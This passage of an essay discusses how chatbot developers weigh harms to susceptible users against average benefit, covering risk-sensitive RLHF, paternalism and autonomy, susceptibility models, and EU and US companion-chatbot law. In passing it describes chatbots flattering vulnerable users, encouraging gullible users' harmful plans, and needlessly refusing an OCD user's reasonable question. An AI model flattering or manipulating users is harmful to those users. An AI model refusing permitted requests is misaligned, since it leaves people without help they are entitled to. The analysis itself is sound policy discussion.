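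Focusing on the tail also magnifies mistakes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this kind of training can multiply the weight of tail cases by as much as 1/α. If α is 2%, a false rating in the tail could count 50 times as much as it would in an ordinary average, so a few malicious or confused raters could do a lot of damage.

Recent papers propose ways to make such training more reliable. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) controls the whole distribution of harm scores instead of their average, and produced less harmful replies than an earlier safety method while remaining about as helpful. *TPO* (2026) trains on preferences using a method meant to work across different user populations. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies a popular method that scores each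 reply relative to a group of others, because the original can treat people unequally when their rewards follow different patterns.

Developers who use these methods still have to choose the moral rule themselves. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong and that cautious training can lower the average benefit. A developer who adopts one of these methods is deciding how much of the majority's benefit to give up, and should say so.

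### Protection and autonomy

Protecting susceptible users can mean overriding what they want, which is paternalism. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with their choices. An adult with OCD who asks whether a locked door is locked is making a reasonable request, and a chatbot that refuses to answer treats them as less competent than other adults. The developer may also be wrong about what is good for the user.

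Harsanyi argues that we should judge a dormitory's fish-heavy diet by whether the residents like fish, whatever our own tastes. By that standard, a user who enjoys validation benefits from it. But in a later essay, also in Sen and Williams's collection, he counts only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, not the ones they show. This allows a developer to protect someone in early psychosis, but also to dismiss any preference they disapprove of as uninformed.

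A narrower position, often called soft paternalism, allows interference only when a choice isn't informed or voluntary. It would support explaining to the person with OCD how reassurance can keep the compulsion going, then letting them choose. If they have told the chatbot in advance not to answer repeated questions, the chatbot is following their own decision when it refuses.

Some protective behavior isn't paternalistic. If a chatbot declines to agree with a user that the neighbors are sending signals, the user is still free to believe it, and nobody has a right to agreement. Chatbots can also undermine autonomy, and the case for respecting a user's wishes is weaker if months of conversation with the chatbot have shaped them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets Europe's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities as a way to protect people's ability to make their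 own decisions.

### Why the pattern of susceptibility matters

The moral rules conflict less if susceptible users also have the most to gain. In the earlier table of invented numbers, good chatbot behavior gives susceptible users 2 points under diathesis-stress, the same as everyone else, and 6 points under differential susceptibility.

Under the diathesis-stress model, protecting susceptible users from poor behavior prevents unusually large losses. Once the chatbot no longer treats them badly, improving it further for them raises the average outcome no more than improving it for anyone else. A developer who still wanted to prioritize them would need a reason like Rawls's or Parfit's.

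Under differential susceptibility, a developer who cared only about the average would also have reason to design for susceptible users. Suppose a design moves these users from neutral to good behavior but makes the chatbot slightly worse for everyone else. If 20% of users are susceptible, the average rises as long as the others each lose less than 1.5 points under differential susceptibility, or 0.5 points under diathesis-stress. If only 2% are susceptible, the limits fall to 0.12 and 0.04 points, so a developer who cared only about the average would have little reason to put them first under either pattern.

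Since the evidence for differential susceptibility is mixed even in children, a developer should prefer choices that work whether or not it holds, such as removing poor behavior. Whether it holds doesn't determine what a developer should do about a true effect reversal, in which the same behavior helps some users and harms others.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and that the European Commission's guidance on it is not legally binding.

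*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains that a company can break the ban without intending to, because a harmful effect is enough. Harm that might be minor for most people can count as significant for a vulnerable group. The ban resembles a fixed limit on harm, since its conditions don't include weighing the harm against benefits to other users.

Many susceptible users fall outside the ban. The Commission says that loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, although a separate ban on manipulation may protect lonely people. Disability covers long-term mental impairments, which could include OCD but perhaps not a first episode of psychosis. The ban also applies only if the system exploits the vulnerability, so an update that harmed susceptible users as a side effect might well be legal. A chatbot that learned to pick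 out gullible users and encourage their harmful plans would come closer to a violation, but gullibility alone isn't one of the vulnerabilities the ban lists.

A company's knowledge can also matter. In discussing discrimination against disadvantaged groups, the Commission says that a company may be exploiting people if it knows its system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause them significant harm, but fails to correct it. Accidental bias is not automatically exploitation. Reporting results by group could therefore expose a company to liability if it does nothing about them. Regulators have good reason to require such reports instead of leaving them to companies that might prefer not to know.

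Twelve US states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

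Most of the stronger protections are for children. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, requires companies to determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were a child (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). From July 2027, companies that allow children must assess the risk of severe psychological harm and other harms to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must submit to independent audits. These rules come close to requiring a separate safety evaluation for one susceptible group. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation will be able to sue (CalMatters, 2026).

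New York went further in October 2026 by banning particular behaviors. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that, from January 1, 2027, companion chatbots may not flatter users under 18, encourage them to keep secrets or suggest that their relationship with the chatbot is real. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot's praise for a teenager's essay could be encouragement or flattery, depending on whether the essay deserves it.

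Adults have fewer protections. California already requires a protocol on suicide and self-harm that covers users of all ages, and several states' protocols also cover other dangers, such as severe emotional crises or eating disorders. But these protocols apply only when a user shows signs of a crisis. An adult with OCD who calmly asks about the front door every night would probably never trigger one.
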